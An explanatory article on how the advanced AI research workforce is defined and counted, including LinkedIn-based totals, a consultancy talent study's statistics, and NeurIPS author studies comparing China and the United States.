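# The size and composition of the advanced AI research workforce

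## Who counts as an advanced AI researcher

The advanced AI research workforce consists of the people who devise, train and test the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Published figures for its size range from hundreds to millions, depending on who is counted. Journalists who write of a few hundred usually mean the people who can lead the development of a new model, while statisticians who arrive at several million have counted everyone who lists AI skills on a networking site.

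AI research has no licensing board or protected title, so it has no official register of practitioners like those for doctors and pilots. In 2019, more than 150 specialists met at Stanford University to discuss how to measure the field. They struggled to define even "AI practitioner" and "AI company", according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020).

The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is the standard guide to counting research staff. It defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". This definition depends on what people do, regardless of their contract, degree or seniority. Technicians who design a project's experiments count as researchers for that project, as do managers who plan the scientific side of the work, but someone hired as a researcher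 who spends the project running other people's experiments counts as a technician. The rule is sensible for AI but hard to use, since outsiders can see job titles, and sometimes degrees, but rarely tasks.

### The populations

Core researchers are a small group said to be hard to replace in building a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of the day. No degree or test identifies them. David Luan, as head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, described them in a 2025 interview as the people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute", meaning the computing power that training requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites his remark as its evidence that the group exists and is small.

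The next group beyond the core is the technical staff of the frontier AI companies, which train such models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek among them). Technical staff are researchers and engineers of every kind, including those who prepare training data, keep clusters of chips running or write the software that customers use, and some of them do no research.

The total headcount of those companies is larger still. It includes sales, legal, recruitment and operations staff, so it rises when a company opens a sales office, even though the company does no more research.

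Publishing AI researchers are the people named on AI papers. Many work at universities, many are doctoral students, and many study subjects with little bearing on frontier models, such as using AI to read medical scans.

The broadest definition includes people with AI skills in any job, from a bank's fraud analyst to a teacher of programming. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that such counts fail to distinguish between people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other work, and people whose tasks AI may change. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), they counted only the builders and estimated that there were about 519,000 in the United States. Their centre's earlier definition would have given nearly 28 million.

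These populations partly nest. Core researchers are part of a company's technical staff, who are part of its headcount. Publishing researchers overlap with company staff but don't include all of them, since many company engineers never sign a paper. Counts based on listed AI skills may also miss staff such as lawyers. Most counts of AI researchers exclude chip designers and data-centre technicians, but some include them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House published in January 2025, treats a "hardware side" as part of AI talent, alongside the people who write algorithms and train models.

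All of these groups can also be divided into capabilities researchers, who aim to make AI systems able to do more, and safety researchers, who aim to prevent them from causing serious harm. Comparisons of the two often define one narrowly and the other broadly. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, cites a claim by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that about 100 people worked on safety and more than 100,000 on capabilities. Todd reached the first number by multiplying ten known groups by ten researchers each. The second is a round figure with no stated definition of who is included, and it cannot refer to the technical staff of frontier companies, who numbered far fewer. Capabilities researchers may still have outnumbered safety researchers, but the ratio of a thousand to one does not compare groups defined in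 the same way.

Safety and capabilities research also overlap in practice. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and the same person may work on both kinds of research in one week. Whether this overlap matters depends on the purpose of the count. A campaign asking people to stop capabilities research needs to know who does it. An inspectorate would also care about expertise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) classes as high-risk anyone likely to carry out forbidden research, either because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources to do it. Many safety researchers would fit that description.

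### One laboratory, four answers

The following laboratory is invented. It employs 1,000 people, and four observers, each using a reasonable definition, report how many AI researchers it has.

| Definition | Whom it takes in | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Everyone on the payroll, lawyers and sales staff included | 1,000 |
| Technical staff | Researchers and engineers, including those who maintain products | 450 |
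| Researchers by task | People who devise and test new methods | 120 |
| Core researchers | People whose departure, in the managers' view, would delay the next model | 30 |

All four observers are right, and they counted on the same day. Ten laboratories of this kind would have either 10,000 or 300 AI researchers, depending on the definition. A reader who sees the larger count for one company and the smaller count for another, without the definitions, will conclude that the first is about 33 times the size of the second, even if the two are identical.

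### Four ways of counting

A common method is to search job profiles. According to *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, LinkedIn counts a member as AI engineering talent if the member lists at least two AI engineering skills or has ever held an AI job. In 2024 seven in every thousand of its more than one billion members met this definition, or about seven million people. The method covers many countries and picks up new occupations quickly, but it relies on what members choose to report about themselves, including their skills (*LinkedIn data*, the method note on the same site). It also counts people who have left the field, such as a machine-learning engineer who moved to banking years ago. Job titles inflate the figure too. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita read the duties in American job advertisements and found that only 52% of those for data scientists described AI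 development. Other people are missing from the data altogether. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) cautions that LinkedIn may represent some regions poorly. It searched for machine-learning researchers among some 3.3 million employees of consulting firms and found roughly 1,100, with a plausible range from about 250 to more than 3,000.

Paper authorship is better evidence that a person did research, since a signed paper has a date, a subject and usually an employer. But author lists miss researchers whose work is not published. If the invented laboratory lets 40 of its 120 researchers put their names to papers, an author count finds 40. The *International Agreement* counts 2,708 named contributors to six models, but gives a figure of the order of 5,000 for the technical staff of the leading companies, partly because Anthropic and xAI disclose too little to count. Nearly half of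 that estimate is therefore an allowance for people the lists do not name. Author lists can also overcount, by including people who helped for a fortnight, people who have since left, and one person under two spellings of a name.

A third approach is to list companies, institutes and university groups, find or estimate the number of staff at each, and add up the numbers. It suits a small field whose members know one another, which is why people who count safety researchers favour it. The list can miss lone professors and safety specialists inside product teams. Someone with a university chair and a part-time company post is counted twice, so the OECD advises treating headcounts that span several employers as counts of jobs rather than people. The total also depends on whom each organisation calls a researcher.

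Expert guesses are the remaining option for populations that no record identifies, above all the core researchers. Insiders know things that a profile does not show, such as who rescued a failing training run, but they disagree. Eight people who spoke to Reuters in 2025 put the elite group anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. Guesses also get repeated without their sources. In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, a Euronews article, Mealha (2026) wrote that "perhaps only a few hundred people" could build frontier systems at scale, and gave no source. The treaty's drafters likewise call a core numbering in the hundreds a common belief, and support it with Luan's interview alone. Readers who see the same figure in several places may think it has been confirmed when the writers have only repeated the same hearsay.

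### Headcount, working time and turnover

A count of researchers can measure the number of people (headcount) or the amount of work they do, in full-time equivalents (FTE). The OECD calculates a person's FTE by dividing the hours they actually spend on research in a year by the hours in a normal working year. A full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3 FTE. Someone on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research for half the year counts as 0.12. No one can count as more than 1 FTE, however long their hours. The OECD recommends checking whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, contributes enough to include.

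Suppose that 80 of the invented laboratory's 120 researchers do only research all year, 30 spend half their time helping customers, and 10 have resigned but stay on the payroll under a clause that forbids them to join a rival. The headcount is 120, but the research effort is 95 FTE. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to such clauses for six to twelve months, on normal salaries and with no active work.

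Full-time equivalent (FTE) is the better measure of how much research gets done. Headcount often matters more for governance, because an inspector has to monitor each person regardless of hours worked, and a half-time researcher can know as many secrets as a full-time one. Mixing the two measures makes comparisons misleading. For example, counting safety researchers in FTE and capabilities researchers by headcount makes the safety side look smaller than it is.

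The period a count covers can cause similar confusion. A count at one date gives a stock of people, while entries and exits over a year are flows. If the invented laboratory starts the year with 114 researchers, hires 24 and loses 18, it ends the year with 120, but 138 people worked there at some point. If the 18 who left join a competitor and both companies report everyone they employed during the year, the combined total counts those 18 twice. The OECD prefers a count at a fixed date for this reason. However, such a count omits people who left last month and still know how the latest model works.

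Any count also becomes less useful over time as people enter and leave the field. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, people move into and out of American AI work through training at American colleges and universities, migration, and moves between AI and other occupations. The Council counted degrees instead of jobs because someone trained in machine learning may work in finance now and return to AI later. But counting only degrees in "artificial intelligence" would miss many people with computer science degrees who could do the same work. In 2022, American universities awarded 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" and 1,484 in "computer science".

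### Why the number matters for governance

Anyone who wants to slow, inspect or redirect AI research through the people who do it needs to know how many there are, partly because interviews and checks on where someone works cost roughly the same per person. A small office could follow 30 people, but following a million would take a surveillance state. Scher thinks the relevant population plausibly numbers in the thousands or tens of thousands, and argues that this limits whom an inspectorate would have to watch, as long as humans rather than AI systems do most of the research. A narrow definition of an advanced AI researcher misses capable people outside the famous companies, while a wide one puts many people under watch who could not build a frontier model.

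A secret project is also more likely to be exposed if more people take part. If each of *n* participants has an independent chance *p* of reporting the project within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, a project of 30 people has about a 26% chance of exposure in a year, one of 120 people about 70%, and one of 450 nearly 99%. Real projects would be harder to expose, since their leaders would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. Larger projects would still be at greater risk, which agrees with the expectation in the *International Agreement* that a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large effort, while a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. A small population therefore makes lawful researchers cheaper to monitor and illegal projects easier to hide.

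How many people must join a refusal before it affects their employer depends on how easily they can be replaced. If the 30 core researchers in the hypothetical laboratory are irreplaceable, 15 of them can stall the next model. But if the company can promote from the other 420 technical staff or hire from outside, 15 resignations would delay it by some months. Pay offers suggest that employers consider these researchers scarce. Reuters reported that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of $2 million, plus $20 million or more in shares, to a few researchers who were thinking of leaving.

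Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead told CNBC in August 2025 that companies could probably find many thousands of suitable people, and that perhaps hundreds of thousands in the world were capable of the work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, Fortune). Meta was making very large offers to his staff at the time, and an employer in that position has good reason to deny that anyone is irreplaceable. His guess also covers people who could do the work, whereas most published counts cover people who already do it. Those who could do it would still need training time and experience with very large computing clusters, which few places outside the frontier companies can offer. A refusal by current researchers would hurt companies for about as long as replacements took to gain that experience, and none of the four counting methods measures that time.

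## Worldwide totals from job profiles, from Tencent to 2026

One company put the worldwide total of AI specialists at about 300,000 in December 2017, and another put it at about 22,000 in February 2018. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) pointed out that estimates of AI talent at the time were inconsistent from study to study. Most of the gap between the two totals exists because the companies used different definitions and so counted different groups of people.

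### Tencent's 300,000

The larger total comes from *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper on AI talent by Tencent Research Institute, the research arm of a Chinese internet company, and BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment site. It places about 200,000 people in industry and about 100,000 at 367 universities that do AI research.

Few people in the university group were established researchers. A little over 6,000 were academics, more than 70,000 were master's or doctoral students, and about 20,000 were listed only as "others". The white paper calls the whole group academic and reserve talent, so it openly includes people still in training. Its estimates of the numbers of AI academics and graduate students are based on a list of universities from CSRankings, a site that ranks computer science departments by their publications.

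For industry, the white paper drew on start-up databases, which listed 2,617 AI start-ups worldwide by June 2017. The 1,078 American start-ups had about 78,700 employees and the 592 Chinese ones about 39,200. Together that is 117,900 people, well over half of the industry total. The white paper uses these figures as its example of AI talent at start-ups, but they count all employees, including sales and office staff. About 17,900 of the employees at the American start-ups worked on processors and chips, a group that most counts of AI researchers leave out.

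The compilers acknowledged that they had worked for less than two months, that their databases were incomplete, and that they had filled in missing values by averaging neighbouring entries. Their figure of 300,000 is best read as a rough estimate of the number of people in the AI industry and its training system in 2017.

The same white paper contains an early version of the claim that very few people matter, stating that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can lead the development of AI. Elsewhere the compilers say that they picked out almost 1,000 leading people for closer study, so the claim may reflect little more than the length of their shortlist. They then profiled 359 of these people, including 24 investors, who are not researchers.

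### Element AI's 22,000

Element AI, a start-up in Montreal that sold AI software, estimated in 2017 that fewer than 10,000 people could build machine-learning systems. It later explained that it had looked only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. For its 2018 report, it searched LinkedIn instead. According to IndustryWeek, a profile had to show a doctorate earned since 2015, a technical term such as "deep learning" or "robotics", and skill with a programming tool such as Python or TensorFlow. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the search found 22,064 people, of whom 3,074 were looking for work.

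The date limit excluded, for example, a professor who had earned her doctorate in 2005, even if she had supervised several of the people who were counted. Without the limit, Element AI put the total at no more than 90,000, about four times as many. Tencent's figure of 300,000 is 3.3 times larger still because it includes students, employees without doctorates, non-technical staff and people who are not on LinkedIn.

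Dropping the doctorate requirement makes an even larger difference. In 2018, Diffbot, whose software extracts facts from web pages, looked for anyone with machine-learning skills, whatever their degree. It found 720,325 people, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*.

Element AI's search also missed most of China's specialists. FactorDaily, an Indian technology news site, reported that the search found 9,010 specialists in the United States, 413 in China and 386 in India. The ratio of US to Chinese specialists was therefore about 22 to one, whereas Tencent's start-up payrolls give a ratio of two to one. Neither ratio measures researchers well, but a real difference in talent is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them. Element AI acknowledged that its sources favoured Western countries and the English language, and that its method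 might not work for China and Japan.

Both companies also had a commercial interest in the subject. A recruitment site benefits from attention to a hiring shortage. As IndustryWeek pointed out, Element AI's services would look more attractive to customers who believed that they could not hire specialists of their own. Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, replied that he wanted governments and universities to train more people. The dispute had no neutral referee, because, as CSET's *US AI Workforce* observes, the field has no commonly accepted definition of an "AI expert". (CSET is the Georgetown centre whose later count of AI developers appeared in the previous section.)

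### Two similar numbers in 2019

The following year, Element AI (2019) reported 36,524 self-identified specialists, a rise of 66%. New graduates alone are unlikely to explain this growth. The 2018 search covered about three years of doctorates, so a fourth year at the same rate would have added about 7,000 people, but the total rose by more than 14,000. If the search kept its starting date, many of the remaining additions were probably people who had added AI terms to existing profiles.

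The same report included a separate count of 22,400 people who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference in 2018 (VentureBeat, 2019). This count, based on publications, is easily confused with the 22,064 LinkedIn profiles of the year before, which relied on people's descriptions of themselves.

Comparing the author counts in the two reports is also risky, because Element AI surveyed three conferences for the 2018 report and 21 for the later one. The count rose from about 5,000 publishing researchers to more than four times that in a year, but Element AI put the real growth in authors between 2017 and 2018 at 19%.

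Women made up 18% of these authors. Another 18% figure, for the share of authors whose papers had a major impact (about 4,000 people), rests on weaker evidence, a summary in BestHub's *Where Are the World’s AI Experts?*. About a third of researchers worked in a different country from the one where they earned their doctorate, according to Mishra and colleagues. A government that estimated its research workforce from the doctorates its universities award could therefore be badly wrong.

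The author count again shows how much LinkedIn missed. China ranked second in the world for highly cited authors but was not among the five countries with the most self-identified specialists, which were the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Germany. The author count, which is based on conference papers, may also leave out private laboratories, think tanks and independent researchers, as TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes.

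| Who was included | Compiler and year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People active at academic AI conferences over seven years | Element AI, 2017 | Under 10,000 |
| LinkedIn members with a doctorate since 2015, AI terms and coding skills | Element AI, 2018 | 22,064 |
| The same, with a doctorate from any year | Element AI, 2018 | Up to 90,000 |
| Authors at 21 AI conferences | Element AI, 2019 | 22,400 |
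| Self-identified AI specialists | Element AI, 2019 | 36,524 |
| Academics, graduate students and company staff | Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin, 2017 | About 300,000 |
| People with machine-learning skills, whatever their degree | Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 |

LinkedIn counted about seven million people as AI engineering talent in 2024, more than 300 times Element AI's 2018 total. The field grew in those years, but LinkedIn's definition is also much looser. It does not require a doctorate, and its list of AI engineering skills includes image processing and "artificial intelligence" itself, according to *LinkedIn data*. Since 2023, however, LinkedIn has put skills such as writing prompts in a separate group called "AI literacy".

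### Searching 3.27 million consultants

*How much technical talent is there?*, the study of consulting firms mentioned in the previous section, tried to identify people who could do research, not just those who listed the right keywords on their profiles. Its aim was to find out whether consultancies could supply staff for AI safety work, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for it.

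They collected company names from personal contacts, web searches, a business database and the affiliations on machine-learning papers. After screening 2,121 organisations, they kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, with about 3,269,000 employees in total. Of these, 284 had fewer than 100 employees, but 20 had at least 10,000. Tata Consultancy Services had about 640,000, so the result depended heavily on a few very large firms.

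To qualify as research staff, a person had to be able to train a language model like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why a training run had failed, and understand research papers. This is a demanding standard for a consultant, but training a frontier model requires much more.

Two reviewers applied the definition to 585 LinkedIn profiles and accepted 153. The researchers then used these judgements to test automatic methods. One keyword filter found 30% of the experts and wrongly accepted 1.9% of the other profiles. Of two language models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 found 59% and wrongly accepted 2.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found 71% but wrongly accepted 17%.

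No single method was good enough, so the researchers combined three keyword filters with three language models. A simple vote would have been misleading because language models often make the same mistakes. All three might wrongly accept an impressive but empty profile, for example, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that measured how often the methods erred together and gave less weight to agreement between methods that shared errors. The combination found 79% of the experts, wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others, and had an overall accuracy of 89%, the highest of any method tested.

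### How a small error swamps a rare occupation

An accuracy of 89% is far too low for counting such a small share of employees. Suppose that 1,121 of the 3,269,000 employees are research staff, and that a search finds 79% of them, or about 886. Suppose also that it wrongly includes only 1% of the other 3,267,879 employees, a much lower error rate than that of the combined method. That adds about 32,680 people. The search then returns about 33,560 names, and fewer than 3% of them belong to research staff.

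Anyone who knows the error rates exactly can correct the total. If the search returns *R* names from *N* employees, finds a share *s* of the real researchers and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others, the true number of researchers is

(*R* − *f* × *N*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

With the figures above, the formula gives 1,121 researchers again. But if the false-positive rate is 0.9%, it gives about 5,300 from the same 33,560 names, and if the rate is 1.1%, the corrected total falls below zero. An uncertainty of a tenth of a percentage point in either direction therefore makes the result useless.

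The study had only 432 rejected profiles from which to measure the false-positive rate. Even if a method had wrongly accepted none of them, its actual rate could be as high as about 0.7%, by a standard rule for 95% confidence (3 divided by 432). At that rate, a population of 3.27 million would produce nearly 23,000 false matches.

The researchers dealt with the problem by assuming in advance that research staff made up an average of 10% of employees in firms with fewer than 100 people and 0.1% in firms with more than 10,000. They then used each person's results to revise the odds. If the combined method is treated as a single yes-or-no test, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 10.7. A profile that tests positive then has about a 54% chance of belonging to a real researcher at a firm of 50 people, but only about a 1% chance at a firm with more than 10,000. This is a sensible way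 to handle rare occupations, but it makes the final count for the largest firms depend strongly on the starting assumption.

### Why the range is so wide

The median estimate was 1,121 research staff, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The interval reflects how much the results varied when the researchers ran the whole calculation 1,000 times, varying the sample of test profiles, the starting assumptions and the measured error rates.

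Much of the uncertainty came from the largest firms. The researchers used language models to process about 250,000 profiles, but these firms had too many to process, so often only the number of keyword matches was available. At Tata Consultancy Services, the three filters returned 305, 3,200 and 5,400 people. The researchers simulated individual records that fitted such totals, then halved the resulting estimates, a correction based on firms for which they had both real and simulated data. They estimated that Tata had 87 research staff, with an interval from 12 to 322. For all 20 of these firms together, the estimate was 401, with an interval from 57 to 1,474.

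The result is firmer for individual firms. The interval excluded zero for 81 firms, which accounted for 890 of the estimated research staff, or 79%. The method detected nobody at another 126. Someone recruiting researchers could use these firm-level results even without trusting the total.

The method failed when the researchers tried it on AI companies. It estimated that Anthropic had 9 research staff among 2,000 employees, which they called implausibly low. They blamed the simulated data and starting assumptions designed for consultancies. An assumption that prevents thousands of false matches at a consultancy can exclude hundreds of real researchers at a frontier AI company. Having the three language models read the profiles did not fully solve the problem. At OpenAI they accepted 397, 454 and 845 of 6,500 people, but the final estimate was only 96.

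### Testing skill directly

People can exaggerate in their profiles, so the researchers also gave some companies a practical test. They approached 97 companies, more than half of which were not on the list of 403 consultancies. Twenty applied and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each company had three days and the equivalent of two full-time staff to build a method that makes a language model "unlearn" selected information in stages. Reviewers scored technical correctness, experimental care, code quality and communication.

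Three companies scored above 90% and received a recommendation for technical AI safety work. Two received a conditional recommendation, and three received none. AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30% and 40% on the same task, though newer models have since replaced both.

The trial gives good evidence that some consulting firms employ people who can do difficult machine-learning work. It gives little evidence of how many, because eight volunteer companies are not a representative sample and each could assign its best two people to a three-day task. The trial also did not test whether the people identified by the profile search were the ones with the skill. The estimate of 1,121 therefore still depends on LinkedIn profiles and the assumptions used to interpret them.

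### What the totals can support

Profile counts are most useful for judging the rough size of a clearly defined group. Even the top of the study's interval, 3,165 people, is about one in a thousand consultancy employees, and these people met a standard well below frontier research. The consultancy figures therefore give little support to Altman's suggestion that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people could do the work of his best staff. They do not settle the question, because the study left out most universities and technology companies, where such people are more likely to work.

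The totals can also show change over time if the compiler repeats the same search, although the count can rise without any new researchers if it becomes fashionable to list AI skills. Comparing countries requires similar coverage in each, which LinkedIn has not provided for China. None of the totals separates out the people who work on frontier models.

A profile search would be an especially poor basis for a register. An inspectorate using the search with a 1% false-positive rate would have to question roughly 37 consultants without the relevant skills for every researcher it found. It would still miss 235 of the 1,121 researchers, and anyone could avoid its attention by deleting a few words from their profile.

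## Counting the authors of the NeurIPS conference

Several research groups have tried to describe the world's leading AI researchers by studying the authors at one conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), instead of searching job profiles. NeurIPS began in 1987 and is now a yearly meeting with refereed papers, invited talks, tutorials and workshops, according to its fact sheet. In 2025 its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, a rate that NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes as similar to previous years.

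### Why these authors stand in for the elite

The usual reasons for choosing NeurIPS come from *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo wanted to follow the people most likely to make breakthroughs. It chose NeurIPS because the conference rejects about three-quarters of submissions and focuses on neural networks and deep learning, which have driven many recent advances. MacroPolo took no position on whether a country gains more from a small elite or from many ordinary engineers.

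It also considered ranking researchers by how often others cite them, but decided against this because survey papers attract citations easily and some groups agree to cite one another. The choice affects the result because citation studies tend to give China a much larger share of world AI research, especially when they include papers with few citations.

Reviewers at NeurIPS judge papers, however, and a paper's acceptance is weaker evidence about each of its authors. Someone who submits three papers, each with an independent 25% chance, has a 58% chance of getting at least one accepted. A first-year student who ran some of the experiments also counts as much as the professor who had the idea. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* repeats the description of NeurIPS authors as the "top 20%" of AI researchers, which uses an acceptance rate for papers to rank people.

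A stricter count would include only people whose papers the organisers chose for a talk. MacroPolo did this for 2022 and found 955 people on 190 papers, which it treated as the most elite group. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists only 77 such papers for 2025, alongside 683 "spotlights" and 4,515 ordinary posters. With five authors each, as in 2022, the 77 papers would have about 385 authors. But the size of this group is a poor measure of change over time, because it depends on how many talks the organisers schedule. About 1.8% of submissions became talks in 2022 and less than 0.4% in 2025.

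### Carnegie China's study of the 2025 authors

The largest study of this kind is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which its Carnegie China centre published in September 2026. It starts from 5,823 accepted papers with 25,677 authors. By comparison, Element AI found 22,400 authors at 21 conferences in 2018. The 5,823 papers are more than the main track accepted, probably because they include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. That track accepted about a quarter of its 1,820 submissions in 2024, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

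Carnegie's researchers then traced the careers of more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of the total, from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career data came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own histories. The researchers used AI coding tools to process the entries, and people checked the results. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* puts the exact number at 10,280 and adds that Carnegie traced 3,153 of the 9,617 authors from 2022 for comparison.

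In the 2025 group, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. If the traced authors are typical, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States rose from about 4,500 to about 8,800 over those three years, while the number in China rose from about 2,600 to about 10,400. The American share fell because the total number of authors grew much faster than the number in the United States.

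Carnegie defines a person's origin as the country where they earned their first degree. In 2025, 57% of the traced authors had earned that degree in China, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% in the United States, down from about 20%. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. A student from Shanghai who went to college in Boston counts as American, and a Malaysian who went to college in Beijing counts as Chinese.

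A country's retention rate is the share of people with a first degree from that country who now work there. China's rate rose from 57% to 69% between 2022 and 2025. Carnegie attributes the rise to more jobs in Chinese AI companies and to tighter American visa rules. The United States kept 89%, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%. India kept 10% of the 411 traced authors who had studied there, according to the Hindustan Times.

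The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of traced authors who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in 2025 alone. About 1,800 of the 5,903 authors with a Chinese first degree now work abroad, while about 100 authors with a foreign first degree work in China. About 2,300 authors with a foreign first degree work in the United States, and about 150 with an American first degree work abroad.

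Carnegie also found that for every author with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China can therefore have the most resident researchers while sending far more people to the United States than it receives from there.

Together the two countries employ about three-quarters of the traced authors. An agreement between their governments could in principle cover most of the people who publish at NeurIPS, but if the sample is typical, it would leave out some 6,400 authors.

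### Why the studies give different figures

MacroPolo produced the first two editions of this work with much smaller samples. For 2019 it drew 175 papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. For 2022 it did the same with 186 papers and 867 authors. In an earlier, narrower trial, MacroPolo (2019) sampled 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames at NeurIPS 2018 and investigated where each had come from.

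Its two editions had already shown the shift from American to Chinese institutions that Carnegie later reported. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 shares as 59% at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%. Carnegie's 2022 figures for the same conference are 46% and 27% because it traced a different and larger set of authors.

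The gap between the two sets of 2022 figures is well within MacroPolo's margin of error of seven percentage points. Its sample of 867 people would have a margin of about 3.3 points if they had been chosen independently, but co-authors often work in the same building, so looking up five from one paper may reveal little more than looking up one. The standard formula gives a margin of seven points for 186 independent papers.

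The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of The Economist's article, reports that 37% of authors worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. According to VnEconomy, The Economist found that 51% had first degrees from China and 12% from the United States.

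| Study | Conference | Authors traced | Working in the US | Working in China | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 675 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 867 | 42% | 28% | Nearly half |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2022 | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| The Economist | 2025 | Almost 4,000 | 32% | 37% | 51% |

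Chance could explain the difference between 37% and 41%, because a sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about four points if each paper counts as one observation. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the six-point gap in Chinese first degrees. Carnegie relied on authors who had filled in their career histories, whereas MacroPolo searches for every author on the chosen papers.

The definition of a workplace may also matter. MacroPolo recorded both the country where each person worked and the country of their employer's headquarters. A researcher at Tencent's US office therefore counts under America by location and under China by headquarters. The Economist's shares refer to Chinese and American organisations, so they may reflect the location of headquarters more closely than Carnegie's do.

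The studies agree more closely on retention. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's finding that nearly 70% of the authors with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China, compared with Carnegie's 69%.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 of MacroPolo's 675 authors from 2019 who had a Chinese first degree and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere, which seems at first to contradict the other results. With only 100 people, chance alone could put the true share still at American institutions anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even 79% would rule out a mass return.

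The findings are consistent because the follow-up and the conference counts cover different people. Most researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed, while more of the younger ones never left China. Among authors from China with a foreign postgraduate degree, the share who had gone back also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist's data. La Nación also quotes the 87% figure, but it comes from the same follow-up, so it is not independent confirmation.

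The Economist suggested that by 2028 China could have twice as many leading researchers as the United States. Carnegie's figures would support an even faster change if the trend continued, since the ratio of Chinese to American workplaces doubled from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. But three years of rapid growth are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly when the growth depends on visa rules and job markets that governments and companies can change.

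### Sampling error and missing profiles

With more than 10,000 people in the sample, chance has little effect on Carnegie's main result. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With *p* = 0.41 and *n* = 10,280, the margin is 0.0095, or about one percentage point, so the true share would probably lie between 40% and 42%. The margin would be slightly smaller if the formula accounted for Carnegie having traced 40% of all the authors, and somewhat larger if it accounted for co-authors who share an employer.

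But the formula assumes that every author was equally likely to be in the sample. Carnegie could trace only people who kept an online profile with their education and current job. Academics have good reasons to keep one, since they regularly submit papers and apply for posts in public. An engineer who helped with one paper at a company may never fill one in. Carnegie warned, according to the Hindustan Times, that its sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry.

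The 15,397 untraced authors could change the result much more than chance could. If 35% of them worked in China, the share for all 25,677 authors would be about 37%, the same as The Economist's figure. If 50% did, it would be about 46%. Tracing another thousand people with good profiles would narrow the margin of error slightly but would not reduce this uncertainty.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares more exactly as 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States, a lead of 6.4 points. By the same arithmetic, that lead would vanish if the American share of the untraced authors were 4.3 points higher than the Chinese share. This is possible because American AI research takes place largely in companies. Carnegie's researchers believe that the shortage of industry authors does not change the direction of their findings for China and the United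 States, though it may for Europe. The Economist also found China ahead, using a smaller sample and a different way of finding people. China's lead is therefore likely, but less certain than a one-point margin of error suggests.

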